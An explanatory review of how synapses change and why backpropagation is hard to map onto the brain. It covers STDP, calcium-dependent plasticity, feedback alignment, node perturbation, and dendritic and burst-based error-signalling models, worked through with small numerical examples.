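# Unsolved questions about how neurons learn, and what they mean for brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

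## Neurons, synapses and what is known about how they change

A brain learns when experience changes it in a lasting way that alters what the animal later does. Neuroscientists widely believe that much of this change happens at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Since the 1970s they have found many ways to make a synapse stronger or weaker in the laboratory, but they have not worked out how a brain coordinates such changes across enormous numbers of synapses so that the animal gets better at catching prey or finding its way home. This gap matters for brain emulation, the proposed copying of a brain's internal workings into a computer, because the copy could keep learning only if it included the brain's learning mechanisms. It also matters to the AI researchers who look to the brain for learning methods that today's machines lack.

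### The cells and their connections

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that gather input, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries output. The output consists of spikes (or action potentials), which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the next cell. The sending neuron is called presynaptic and the receiving one postsynaptic. At an excitatory synapse the neurotransmitter is usually glutamate, which pushes the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold at which that cell fires a spike. At an inhibitory synapse it is usually GABA, which makes the receiving cell less likely to fire. The strength, or weight, of a synapse is the size of its effect on the receiving cell. Synaptic plasticity means any lasting change in the strength or existence of a connection between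 two neurons.

A neuron receives thousands of inputs every minute (Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström, 2012, *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*). Whatever process separates the useful inputs from the useless ones has to rely on information from the cell's neighbours.

Much of what follows concerns the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex and hippocampus. Animals need the hippocampus to form new memories of places and events. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a single long apical dendrite that rises from the top and ends in fine, distant branches called the tuft. In CA1, the output region of the hippocampus, fibres from the neighbouring region CA3 contact branches fairly close to the cell body, while fibres from the entorhinal cortex contact the distant ones. When both sets of fibres fire together, the dendrite can produce a plateau potential,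 a calcium-driven surge of voltage that lasts at least 50 milliseconds and makes the cell body fire a burst of spikes, according to *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, a 2025 review by Madar, Milstein and colleagues. The neuron therefore has two partly separate places where input can accumulate, and several theories of learning depend on this.

The cortex consists of many areas in a rough hierarchy. Feedforward connections run from areas close to the senses to areas further on, for example from areas that respond to edges in an image to areas that respond to whole objects. Feedback connections run the other way, and many end on apical tufts. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) treats these two-way excitatory connections as a well-established and fairly distinctive property of the cortex.

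### Strengthening, weakening and Hebb's proposal

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that stimulating a pathway into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits left its synapses stronger long after the stimulation ended. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation (LTP). Other patterns of stimulation produce a lasting decrease, called long-term depression (LTD).

At many excitatory synapses, both LTP and LTD depend on the NMDA receptor. Glutamate binds to it, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks its channel, so glutamate alone lets little calcium in. If the receiving cell is already strongly active, the change in voltage expels the magnesium and calcium flows in. The receptor therefore opens fully only when the sending and receiving cells are active together. Whether LTP or LTD follows depends on how much calcium enters and for how long. Feldman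 (2012) summarises early experiments in which strong depolarisation (a large rise in the cell's voltage) led to LTP, and weaker, more sustained depolarisation led to LTD.

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed something of this kind in 1949, well before anyone could test it. If one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, he suggested, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. He offered this as an assumption, because he needed a way for memory to outlast the activity that began it. In its simplest modern form the proposal becomes a learning rule, a statement of how a synapse changes given the signals available to it:

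Δw = α × (presynaptic firing rate) × (postsynaptic firing rate)

Here Δw is the change in weight and α is a small positive constant. Simulated networks that follow rules of this family form groups of cells that fire together, and can store and recall patterns.

*Spike-timing dependent plasticity* (Sjöström and Gerstner, 2010) describes two defects in the simple version of Hebb's rule. First, the rule includes no weakening, so the weights can only rise. Second, it is unstable, because an input that drives the cell hard grows stronger, then drives the cell harder and grows stronger still. Modellers deal with this by limiting the weights or rescaling them as they go.

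### The spike-timing rule

Hebb's wording implies an order, since a cell can help fire another only if it fires first. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, measured how much the order matters. They grew neurons from embryonic rats in a dish, recorded from connected pairs, and made the two cells fire in a fixed sequence sixty times, once a second. When the postsynaptic spike followed the input by up to about 15 milliseconds, the synapse was on average 48 per cent stronger twenty to thirty minutes later. This increase appeared in 13 of 14 connections. When the postsynaptic spike came first, the synapse was 18 per cent weaker. When the gap was longer than about 20 milliseconds, in either order, they found essentially no change. Blocking NMDA receptors prevented both the strengthening and the weakening.

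This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. Sjöström and Gerstner give the usual equation for it. Let x be the time of the postsynaptic spike minus the time at which the presynaptic spike arrives. Each pair of spikes then changes the weight by

W(x) = A₊ × exp(−x/τ₊) when x is positive

W(x) = −A₋ × exp(x/τ₋) when x is negative

where A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ are around 10 milliseconds.

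Suppose, for example, that A₊ is 1.33 per cent of the starting strength and that successive changes add. A postsynaptic spike 5 milliseconds after the input then strengthens the synapse by 1.33 × e^−0.5, or 0.81 per cent, and sixty pairings strengthen it by 48 per cent, the average that Bi and Poo found. Sixty pairings strengthen it by 11 per cent if the gap is 20 milliseconds, and by half a per cent if it is 50 milliseconds. At one second the exponential factor is e^−100, so the change is effectively zero. In the reverse order, with A₋ at 0.5 per cent, sixty pairings at 5 milliseconds weaken the synapse by 18 per cent.

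A synapse could follow this rule using only signals physically present at the synapse or its two neurons. In one version, each arriving spike leaves a trace that fades within tens of milliseconds, and a postsynaptic spike strengthens the synapse in proportion to what remains of the trace. The trace might be glutamate still bound to receptors. Rules of this sort are called local, and locality is a large part of the appeal of STDP because any rule that a real synapse follows must be local.

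### Where the classic rule falls short

In the example, one pairing changes the synapse's strength by less than one per cent, and typical experiments use 50 to 100 pairings. Animals can learn from one or a few experiences, and Madar and colleagues conclude that STDP is too weak to support this.

A more damaging result concerns the calcium in the fluid around the cells. Bi and Poo used a concentration of 3 millimolar. In the living rodent hippocampus, the level is typically about 1.3 millimolar and stays below 1.8, but experimenters raise it because extra calcium makes their recordings more stable. Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, repeated the pairing experiment in hippocampal slices at several calcium concentrations, using single spikes and roughly one pairing every three seconds.

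| Calcium (millimolar) | Input before spike | Spike before input |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24% stronger | 32% weaker |
| 1.8 | 27% weaker | 29% weaker |
| 1.3 | no significant change | no significant change |

The textbook curve appeared only at the artificial calcium concentrations. At 1.3 millimolar, 100 or more pairings did not change the synapse. Faster firing restored the curve. At ten pairings a second, input before the spike strengthened the synapse by 29 per cent, and the opposite order weakened it. Bursts of three postsynaptic spikes at 1.3 millimolar restored the weakening but not the strengthening. So timing still matters near the natural calcium level, but apparently only while neurons fire fast or in bursts. Inglebert and colleagues cite figures showing that about 80 per cent of firing events in resting hippocampal pyramidal cells are single spikes, so the classic rule would not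 change these cells' synapses most of the time.

This evidence comes from one type of synapse in a brain slice. For the neocortex, the large sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* reports a simulation with a similar result. At 1.2 millimolar calcium, the changes were smaller, and strengthening required firing at 30 spikes a second or more. According to the paper, there was no known neocortical experiment under those conditions.

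The rule also differs from place to place. Bi and Poo saw no change at excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons. In the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions, the rule can be reversed. *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairing spikes once a second in rat brain slices strengthened synapses when the postsynaptic spike came first and weakened them when it came second. Earlier experiments had found the usual order in the striatum with inhibition blocked, so even the direction of the rule depends on the surrounding circuit. The 2026 study also tested random intervals between pairings, as in a living brain, at the same average rate. Synapses then strengthened even when the two spikes were about 50 milliseconds apart, where regular pairing had done nothing, and the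 weakening largely disappeared. At gaps of about 200 milliseconds, nothing changed either way. Regular pairing at ten a second strengthened the synapse whichever spike came first.

Fewer tests have been done against data from living animals, and their results are harder to interpret. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal passes a particular spot, called the cell's place field. *Learning in living mice defies classic synaptic plasticity rule*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, reports on a modelling study from Mark Sheffield's laboratory at the University of Chicago that used recordings from 11 mice exploring a virtual track. Many place fields shifted as the mice became familiar with the track. Simulated CA1 cells that followed a Hebbian timing rule developed wider fields that did not shift. Cells that followed behavioural timescale synaptic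 plasticity (BTSP), in which a plateau potential changes synapses active within seconds of it, reproduced the shifts. Sheffield calls Hebbian plasticity nearly "useless" for modelling CA1. He also co-wrote the review by Madar and colleagues, so the review and this study are not independent. Neither rule in its standard form fitted the cells in CA3. The timing rule has better support elsewhere in the brain. Dembitskaya and colleagues cite changes resembling STDP in the motor cortex of mice pressing a lever.

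### From one synapse to a better performance

Even if further experiments removed all these difficulties and gave an exact rule for every synapse in the brain, each based on the spikes of its two neurons, those rules would not explain how synaptic changes improve a skill. Suppose a person is learning to throw darts, and during a throw an input reaches a neuron in the motor cortex 5 milliseconds before the neuron fires. The spike-timing rule strengthens that synapse whether the dart hits or misses. Whether the change improves the next throw depends on which muscles the neuron's output eventually reaches and on what millions of other synapses did during the same throw, and the two spike times don't contain that information.

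Madar and colleagues call Hebbian plasticity unsupervised because it registers correlations but has no explicit means of picking out the synapses that ought to change to reach a goal. O'Reilly goes further and calls it "essentially a non-starter" as an account of what the cortex computes, because he sees no reason to expect a network with many layers to learn by extracting regularities of co-activation. He is arguing for his own theory, however, and having no reason to expect success does not prove that such a network would fail. The cortex may well pick up regularities in its input, but it is hard to see how that could be all it does, since people and animals also improve at tasks where they get feedback on whether they were right or wrong.

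In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry it out. These levels help describe what a full answer would look like. In sorting a hand of cards, for example, the goal is to put the cards in order. A player can do this by inserting each new card in its place or by repeatedly picking out the lowest card left, and either procedure would work in fingers or in a machine. An observer who knew everything about the fingers would still not know which procedure the player used.

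At the level of computation, an account of learning would state what improves, perhaps the accuracy of the brain's predictions or the amount of reward the animal obtains. At the level of the algorithm, it would give the learning rule for each kind of synapse and explain how information about success or failure reaches that synapse. It would also have to show, mathematically or in simulation, that a network as large and as layered as a brain improves when its synapses follow those rules. At the level of the tissue, researchers would have to identify the cells, receptors and molecules that carry out the rules, and show that interfering with them stops the improvement in the way the theory predicts. Work on LTP and STDP has revealed a great deal about the tissue and suggested some candidate pieces of an algorithm, but it has done very little to connect either to a goal.

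O'Reilly applies the same three levels more strictly. At the first level, he accepts only a procedure with proven power, and he thinks only backpropagation, the algorithm that trains today's neural networks, qualifies. Marr's question is more open, because the brain might improve by a procedure that nobody has yet written down.

Several questions about how synapses change remain open. When an action turns out well or badly, which of the synapses that took part should change, and in which direction? Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment. How can a synapse that was active during the action change because of a result that comes seconds or minutes later, long after a timing window of tens of milliseconds has closed? Which rule, or mixture of rules, do synapses follow in an awake, behaving animal? Is a memory that lasts for years stored in the strengths of synapses, in the pattern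 of which neurons connect to which, or somewhere inside the cells?

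## Credit assignment, and why backpropagation is hard to fit to the brain

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) splits credit assignment into two steps. The first is to find which units of a network influence the result. The second is to change the synapses between those units, according to that influence, so that the result improves.

Credit assignment is difficult because of both depth and time. Depth matters because most neurons affect behaviour only through other neurons. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in visual, associative and speech areas at once, and the value of a change in the visual area depends on what the later areas do with its output. Time matters because results often come late, which is a problem even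 for a single layer of synapses. Depth is a problem even when the result arrives at once, as a network of three neurons is enough to show.

### Three neurons in a chain

Suppose an input neuron drives a hidden neuron (one that is neither input nor output), which drives an output neuron. Each neuron's activity equals the activity of the neuron before it multiplied by the weight between them. Activity here means how far a neuron's firing rate is above or below its resting rate, so it can be negative.

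Let the input be 1, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 2. The hidden neuron's activity is then 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2, the error (output minus target) is −1. Modellers usually measure the size of a mistake by a loss, here half the square of the error, which comes to 0.5. The gradient for a synapse is the amount by which the loss would change, per unit of change in the weight, if that weight changed slightly:

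gradient for the second weight = error × hidden activity = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

gradient for the first weight = error × second weight × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

A negative gradient means the loss falls as the weight rises, so both weights should go up. If each increases by a tenth of the size of its gradient, the first becomes 0.7 and the second 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

If the second weight is instead −2, the hidden neuron inhibits the output neuron. The output becomes −1, the error becomes −3, and the gradient for the first weight becomes −3 × −2 × 1, or +6, so the first weight should now go down. Yet the input is still 1, the hidden activity is still 0.5, and the error is still negative. A rule that used only these three quantities would push the first weight the same way in both cases, and one of them would be wrong. The missing quantity is the second weight, which belongs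 to a synapse on another cell.

Backpropagation gives each hidden neuron its own share of the output error by adding up the errors of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If a hidden neuron feeds two output neurons through weights of 2 and −1, and their errors are −1 and −3, its share is (2 × −1) + (−1 × −3), or +1, so it should be slightly less active. The gradient for each weight is the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's share. The calculation is repeated for each earlier layer, so one backward pass yields the gradient for every weight in the network. Changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network would give the same numbers, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs.

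### The backward weights

Within a few years of backpropagation becoming popular, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained about the enthusiasm. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) said that most neural networks of the time were "unrealistic in important respects". One of his concerns was that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need information to travel rapidly back along an axon from each of its synapses.

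The theorist Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem. Chemical synapses pass signals in one direction only. Axons carry some material back towards the cell body, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, cite evidence that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than forward activity. A second set of neurons could carry the error back quickly, but each feedback synapse would then need the same strength as its forward counterpart, and it is hard to see what would keep the two equal. David Zipser and David Rumelhart proposed giving both synapses identical changes. If the two start equal, this amounts to backpropagation, but *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* points out that it also brings back the implausible symmetry. Whittington and Bogacz add that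 cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, and a two-way connection does not guarantee equal strengths.

Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn without the symmetry. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the output error back through fixed random weights. If the backward connection in the chain has a fixed weight of 1, the signal for the first weight is error × 1 × input, whatever the second weight is. When the second weight is 2, the signal is −1 and the true gradient is −2, so the first weight moves in the right direction but half as far. When the second weight is −2, the signal is −3 and the true gradient is +6, so the first weight goes up when it should go down.

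The chain recovers because the second weight is also learning. Its gradient depends only on the error at the output neuron and the activity of the hidden neuron. As the first weight rises, the hidden neuron becomes more active, and because the output is still too low, the second weight rises too. When the steps are small, the second weight always equals half the square of the first weight, minus 2.125, so the two weights move along a parabola.

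| | First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Error at its worst | 1.19 | −1.42 | −1.69 | −3.69 |
| Second weight reaches zero | 2.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| End | 2.43 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The error grows, then shrinks to zero. By the end the second forward weight is positive, like the fixed backward weight, so the backward signal now has the right sign. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, maps the same kind of chain from many starting points. Most led to solutions like this one. A small region led to solutions where the backward signal kept the wrong sign, but weights that started near zero avoided that region. A single synapse does not normally switch from inhibition to excitation, so a weight that changes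 sign in this example has to represent the combined effect of several connections.

In a larger network, the backward weights form a matrix of random numbers, B, and the forward weights from the hidden layer to the output form a matrix W. Learning can proceed as long as, on average,

eᵀWBe > 0

where e is the list of output errors. Geometrically, the teaching signal from the random weights must point within 90 degrees of the one that backpropagation would send. In the simulations by Lillicrap and colleagues, the angle began at about 90 degrees and soon narrowed, though it never reached zero. They trace the narrowing to the route seen in the chain. The random weights shape the first layer of synapses, the first layer shapes the hidden activity, and the hidden activity shapes the forward weights to the output.

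On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units misclassified 2.1 per cent of the test images with feedback alignment and 2.4 per cent with backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. When the experimenters removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections at random, the error with feedback alignment was still only 2.4 per cent. They had chosen most of the settings to suit backpropagation, so the comparison does not seem biased towards their own method.

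Results for deeper networks are more mixed. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that performance gets worse as layers are added, and *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports poor learning in a five-layer network that was shown the digits one at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error directly to every hidden layer through its own random weights. By contrast with the other two studies, very deep networks trained this way reached zero error on their training examples, and fully connected ones did almost as well on test images as with backpropagation. Random feedback can therefore train deep networks, but success seems to depend on the route the error takes and on how the network is trained. How well the method works beyond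 small images is a separate question.

Weight transport was long the most prominent objection to backpropagation in the brain. The strict form of this objection is now much weaker, because error signals can be useful without exact copies of the forward weights. It is still uncertain whether random feedback, or anything like it, would be accurate enough for a hierarchy as deep as the cortex.

### Signs, phases, slopes and spikes

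The errors in backpropagation can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. A neuron with a steady background rate could signal both kinds of error by speeding up or slowing down. If it normally fires ten times a second, it could signal +3 by firing thirteen times and −3 by firing seven. Lillicrap and colleagues compare their feedback neurons to climbing fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. These fibres are always active. When they fire faster, certain synapses weaken, and when they slow down, the same synapses strengthen. A cell that rarely fires could signal only small negative errors this way, because its rate can hardly fall. Using separate cells for positive and negative errors would avoid that limit but require more wiring.

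The brain also needs a source for the error. *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that it is unclear where the target outputs would come from. Lillicrap and colleagues answer that the world can provide them. An animal can compare what it perceives with what it expected, or the movement it made with the one it intended, and neurons in several brain systems respond to these mismatches. But a mismatch like this does not show how wrong a particular neuron in an earlier area was. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear how the brain computes and carries errors specific to individual neurons.

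Computers run backpropagation in two separate phases. The forward pass calculates and stores the activity of every unit. The backward pass starts only after that, and the synapses in each layer must wait until the errors have come back through all the later layers. Bengio and colleagues objected that a brain would need a precise clock to alternate between the phases. Lillicrap and colleagues built a network without such a clock, using three hidden layers of 1,500 units each. Its forward and feedback neurons were active at the same time, and its synapses changed at every step. A new image appeared every five steps, without a pause. The final test error was 1.8 per cent.

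Another answer is that the two streams reach different parts of the neuron. Feedforward input reaches a pyramidal neuron near its cell body, while feedback reaches its apical tuft, so one cell might handle both at once. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this arrangement in mice.

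These replies address timing better than they address feedback. In the simulation by Lillicrap and colleagues, feedback changed the synapses but did not affect the activity of the neurons receiving it. Feedback in a real cortex does affect that activity, and Lillicrap and colleagues leave open how the same connections could both help an animal interpret what it sees now and train it for the future. Some models use the change in activity to learn, by comparing a neuron's activity before and after the target arrives. Whittington and Bogacz note that these models need a control signal to indicate whether the target is present, since the synapses should not change in the same way while the network is only making a prediction, and that it isn't clear the brain has such a signal.

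The objection about derivatives arises because real neurons do not respond in proportion to their input. A small change in input hardly changes the output of a neuron that is nearly silent or firing close to its maximum. Backpropagation therefore multiplies each neuron's share of the error by the slope of its response at that moment. Bengio and colleagues argued that the feedback pathway would need precise values of this slope for every neuron in the forward pathway.

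Feedback alignment needs much less. For the S-shaped response curve in the digit network, the slope is h × (1 − h), where h is the neuron's own activity on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and 0.09 when h is 0.9. A synapse could get this value from the cell it sits on, and no cell has to send its slope to another. Lillicrap and colleagues also found that a rough approximation worked nearly as well as the exact slope. This is the traditional objection with the most convincing answer, although a pyramidal neuron with two partly separate input zones may not have a single response curve from which to take a slope.

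Spikes make the slope harder to define. A neuron with a fixed threshold either fires or does not, so a small change in input usually makes no difference to its output, but at the threshold the output jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so the gradient can't guide learning. Modellers can avoid this by treating a spike as a chance event whose probability rises smoothly with input, as Lillicrap and colleagues did in their network of 1,500-unit layers. Others have adapted error feedback to spiking networks directly. *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* describes SuperSpike, a method by Friedemann Zenke and Surya Ganguli that learns complex sequences. So spikes do not rule out learning from errors. However, the simulation by Lillicrap and colleagues was simplified in ways that favoured the theory. Its neurons had no fixed thresholds and no recovery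 period after a spike, and its feedback neurons sent graded values instead of spikes.

Recent surveys still repeat many of the old objections. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the two phases, the stored activities and the exact copies of the forward weights. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that backpropagation separates training from use in a way the brain probably does not. These are good reasons to doubt that neurons carry out the algorithm as programmers write it, but weaker reasons to doubt that the brain approximates it, because simulated networks have learned without exact copies of the weights, without alternating phases and without sending slopes from cell to cell. The simulations show that such learning is possible, but not whether the cortex does it.

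### Learning from one broadcast reward

A brain could avoid the backward pathway by using a scalar teaching signal, a single value broadcast to all neurons. Backpropagation and feedback alignment instead use vectorized signals, which differ from neuron to neuron. Chemicals such as dopamine are natural candidates for carrying a broadcast because they reach very many synapses at once.

For one number to be useful, the neurons have to try things out. In node perturbation, the activity of each neuron varies slightly at random. If the result is better than usual, synapses change to make that variation more likely next time, and if it is worse they change the other way. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) gives a version of the rule for one layer, which in general form is

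Δw = −(η/σ²) × (L′ − L) × ξ × x

Here x is the input to the synapse, ξ is the random noise in the receiving neuron, σ² is its variance, L′ and L are the losses with and without the noise, and η sets the step size. Weight perturbation works the same way, except that the noise is in the weights.

The chain shows how well this works when little else is going on. With the second weight at 2, raising the hidden neuron's activity by 0.1 moves the output from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. The loss falls by 1.8 per unit of activity, close to the true gradient of −2. With the second weight at −2, the same nudge moves the output from −1 to −1.2 and raises the loss from 4.5 to 5.12, a rise of 6.2 per unit against a true gradient of +6. The sign is right both times, although no information about the second weight was sent to the first synapse, because the nudge passed through the second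 weight to reach the output and the change in the loss reflected that weight.

A brain cannot repeat the same moment with and without the nudge, so it would have to compare each result with an expected one, and a poor expectation adds more noise. The nudge also has to be a suitable size. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) measured how closely node perturbation followed backpropagation in a network with three hidden layers. The match was stable for noise variances from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, but above 10⁻³ the noise began to disturb the network itself.

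The larger difficulty is the number of neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary at once, each up or down by the same small amount at random, and each has an equally large effect on the loss. The change in the loss then combines 1,000 contributions. For any one neuron, its own contribution is the signal and the other 999 are noise. Because their signs are random, the 999 partly cancel, and their total is typically about √999, or 32, times the size of the signal. A single trial therefore changes a synapse in the right direction only about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging over many trials reduces the noise by the square root of their number, so it takes 999 trials for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. At one trial a second, ten million neurons would need nearly four months of continuous practice to reach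 that point for a single set of weights.

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated the slowdown exactly for a linear network with one layer of weights. With each method's step size set for the fastest learning, node perturbation was slower than following the true gradient by a factor equal to the number of output units, so a network with 1,000 outputs would learn a thousand times more slowly. Weight perturbation was slower still, because the largest usable step shrinks as the number of independent noise dimensions grows, and a network has many more weights than neurons.

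These results come from a very simple network, and how well perturbation works depends on more than the number of neurons. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, cites work by Züge and colleagues in which weight perturbation could match or beat node perturbation, depending on how long each trial lasted and how many dimensions the task effectively had. A brain might also confine the variation to a small group of neurons relevant to the skill being learned, which would reduce the number of trials needed. Theorists have applied perturbation models to birdsong, for instance.

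Experiments in Inoue's 2023 master's thesis suggest that perturbation slows learning more than it lowers final accuracy, at least in a shallow network. Züge and colleagues had reached 92.3 per cent on the handwritten digits with weight perturbation after 50,000 updates, against 97.7 per cent with gradient descent. Inoue reached about 97 per cent with some 450,000 updates, each based on at least 4,000 images. That makes 1.8 billion image presentations, which would take 57 years at one image a second. After only ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation scored 90.2 per cent with one hidden layer and 73.1 per cent with five, while backpropagation scored 97.4 per cent.

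Broadcast reward probably plays some part in how animals learn, but learning from it is slow, which makes it a poor candidate for training a deep cortex on its own. Lillicrap and colleagues agree, and they describe a spectrum of possible learning rules between a single global signal and an exact gradient for each neuron. Feedback alignment falls between the two. So does a scheme they cite in which each neuron receives both the reward and the population's overall decision. Adding the decision sped up learning on simple two-way choices.

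## Proposed ways for cortex to carry error signals

For a synapse deep in the cortex to change in the right direction, something at that synapse has to reflect its own neuron's share of the error. Theorists disagree about what that is. It could be a voltage in a dendrite, the firing of a special class of cells, or the difference between a neuron's activity at two moments, which a recording of either moment alone would miss. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) offers one useful way to sort these theories, based on what an experimenter could measure. It calls an error explicit if a probe in the right part of a neuron could in principle detect it, and implicit if the synapse derives it from other signals.

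The three-neuron chain from the previous section makes the theories easier to compare. Its input is 1, its first weight is 0.5 and its target output is 2. Most of these theories define the error as target minus output, so the signs here are the reverse of those above, and a positive share means the neuron should be more active. When the second weight is 2, the output is 1 and backpropagation gives the hidden neuron a share of +2. When the second weight is −2, the output is −1 and the share is −6. A workable theory has to give the hidden neuron's share the correct sign in both cases.

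### In the apical dendrite

If feedforward and feedback input stay partly separate within a pyramidal neuron, a synapse could compare them. Von Hünerbein and colleagues start from a simple 2014 model by Urbanczik and Senn, in which ordinary inputs reach a dendrite while a teaching input acts directly on the cell body. The synapses on the dendrite follow the rule

Δw = η × (actual firing rate − rate the dendrite alone would produce) × presynaptic rate

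where η sets the step size. Suppose the dendrite alone would make the cell fire ten times a second and the teaching input raises this to fourteen. The active synapses strengthen until the dendrite alone produces fourteen, and after that the teaching input makes no difference.

A neuron in the middle of a hierarchy has no such teaching input from outside. João Sacramento and colleagues proposed a source for one in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018). In their model, each pyramidal cell has a cell body, a basal compartment for feedforward input and an apical compartment for feedback. Nearby inhibitory cells, called interneurons, also connect to the apical compartment. While no target is present, the circuit adjusts until the interneurons match the activity of the area above, so that their inhibition cancels the feedback. When a target then shifts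 the output, the feedback changes but the inhibition does not, and the difference between them is the error. This error shifts the activity of the cell body slightly, and each basal synapse changes in proportion to that shift multiplied by its own input.

Suppose the target moves the chain's output a tenth of the way toward it, from 1 to 1.1. Feedback through a weight of 2 delivers 2.2 to the hidden neuron's apical dendrite, and inhibition removes 2.0, leaving +0.2. If the second weight is −2 instead, the output moves from −1 to −0.7. The feedback is then 1.4, and the interneurons still remove 2.0, leaving −0.6. Both remainders are a tenth of the share that backpropagation would assign. They are correct only because the backward weight equals the forward weight, so the model still has the weight transport problem. Von Hünerbein and colleagues list several ways a brain might make the two weights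 match. In one, feedback synapses use random fluctuations in activity to estimate the forward weights.

The anatomy partly fits, since one class of interneuron, identified by the peptide somatostatin, mostly contacts apical dendrites. But the cancellation has to be very accurate, because any missing or excess inhibition registers as an error even when the output is correct. Von Hünerbein and colleagues think such accuracy is hard to reconcile with real interneurons, which combine inputs from different cells nonlinearly. If the theory is right, interneurons should closely track pyramidal activity when there is no error, and a recording from the apical dendrite during learning should show the error.

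Small networks of this type do learn. In *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits*, a related circuit with 300 hidden pyramidal neurons and 40 interneurons classified handwritten digits about as well as a network trained by backpropagation. That circuit had only one hidden layer, though. Max and colleagues, who are promoting a rival circuit, report from extensive simulations that models of this type do not scale to more than two areas. Four of these five researchers also co-wrote the review by von Hünerbein and colleagues, which more cautiously calls it unresolved whether such models scale.

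### In bursts of spikes

A neuron in a deep network must both use the error signal and pass it on, but its only axon already carries its activity. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed that single spikes and bursts could carry different messages along the same axon. Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy* describes how this would let sensory processing continue while the network learns.

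In the model, a single spike and a burst each count as one event. Feedforward input sets how often events occur, and apical input sets the probability that an event is a burst. The receiving synapses separate the two signals. On the feedforward route, synapses weaken briefly after each spike, so a burst has about the same effect as a single spike. On the feedback route, synapses strengthen briefly when spikes follow each other quickly, so single spikes have almost no effect and bursts get through. The feedback synapses end on the apical dendrites of the area below, where they change that area's chance of bursting in turn. The learning rule is

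Δw = η × (B − P × S) × E

where S is the number of events, B is the number of bursts among them and P is the usual probability of a burst. E is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark left at a synapse by recent activity, which here is a running average of the presynaptic input. If a neuron produces 20 events and usually bursts in a fifth of them, the expected number of bursts is four. Six bursts strengthen the recently active synapses, three weaken them, and four leave them alone.

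The pyramidal neurons of layer 5 fit the theory best. The cortex has six layers of cells, numbered from the surface inwards, which are unrelated to the layers of an artificial network. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons tend to burst when the apical dendrite and the cell body are active together. The theory predicts that the fraction of events that are bursts carries information about errors, while the overall rate of events carries information about the stimulus.

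Neurons produce some bursts even when there is no error, and the area below receives these as false error signals. The original model therefore needed a separate phase to measure the usual rate of bursting before it could learn. In a 2022 version, Greedy and colleagues added a second feedback connection that subtracts the expected bursts, so the model can learn continuously. In a 2025 version, Stuck and colleagues used long bursts for positive errors and short bursts for negative ones, but they acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence for this.

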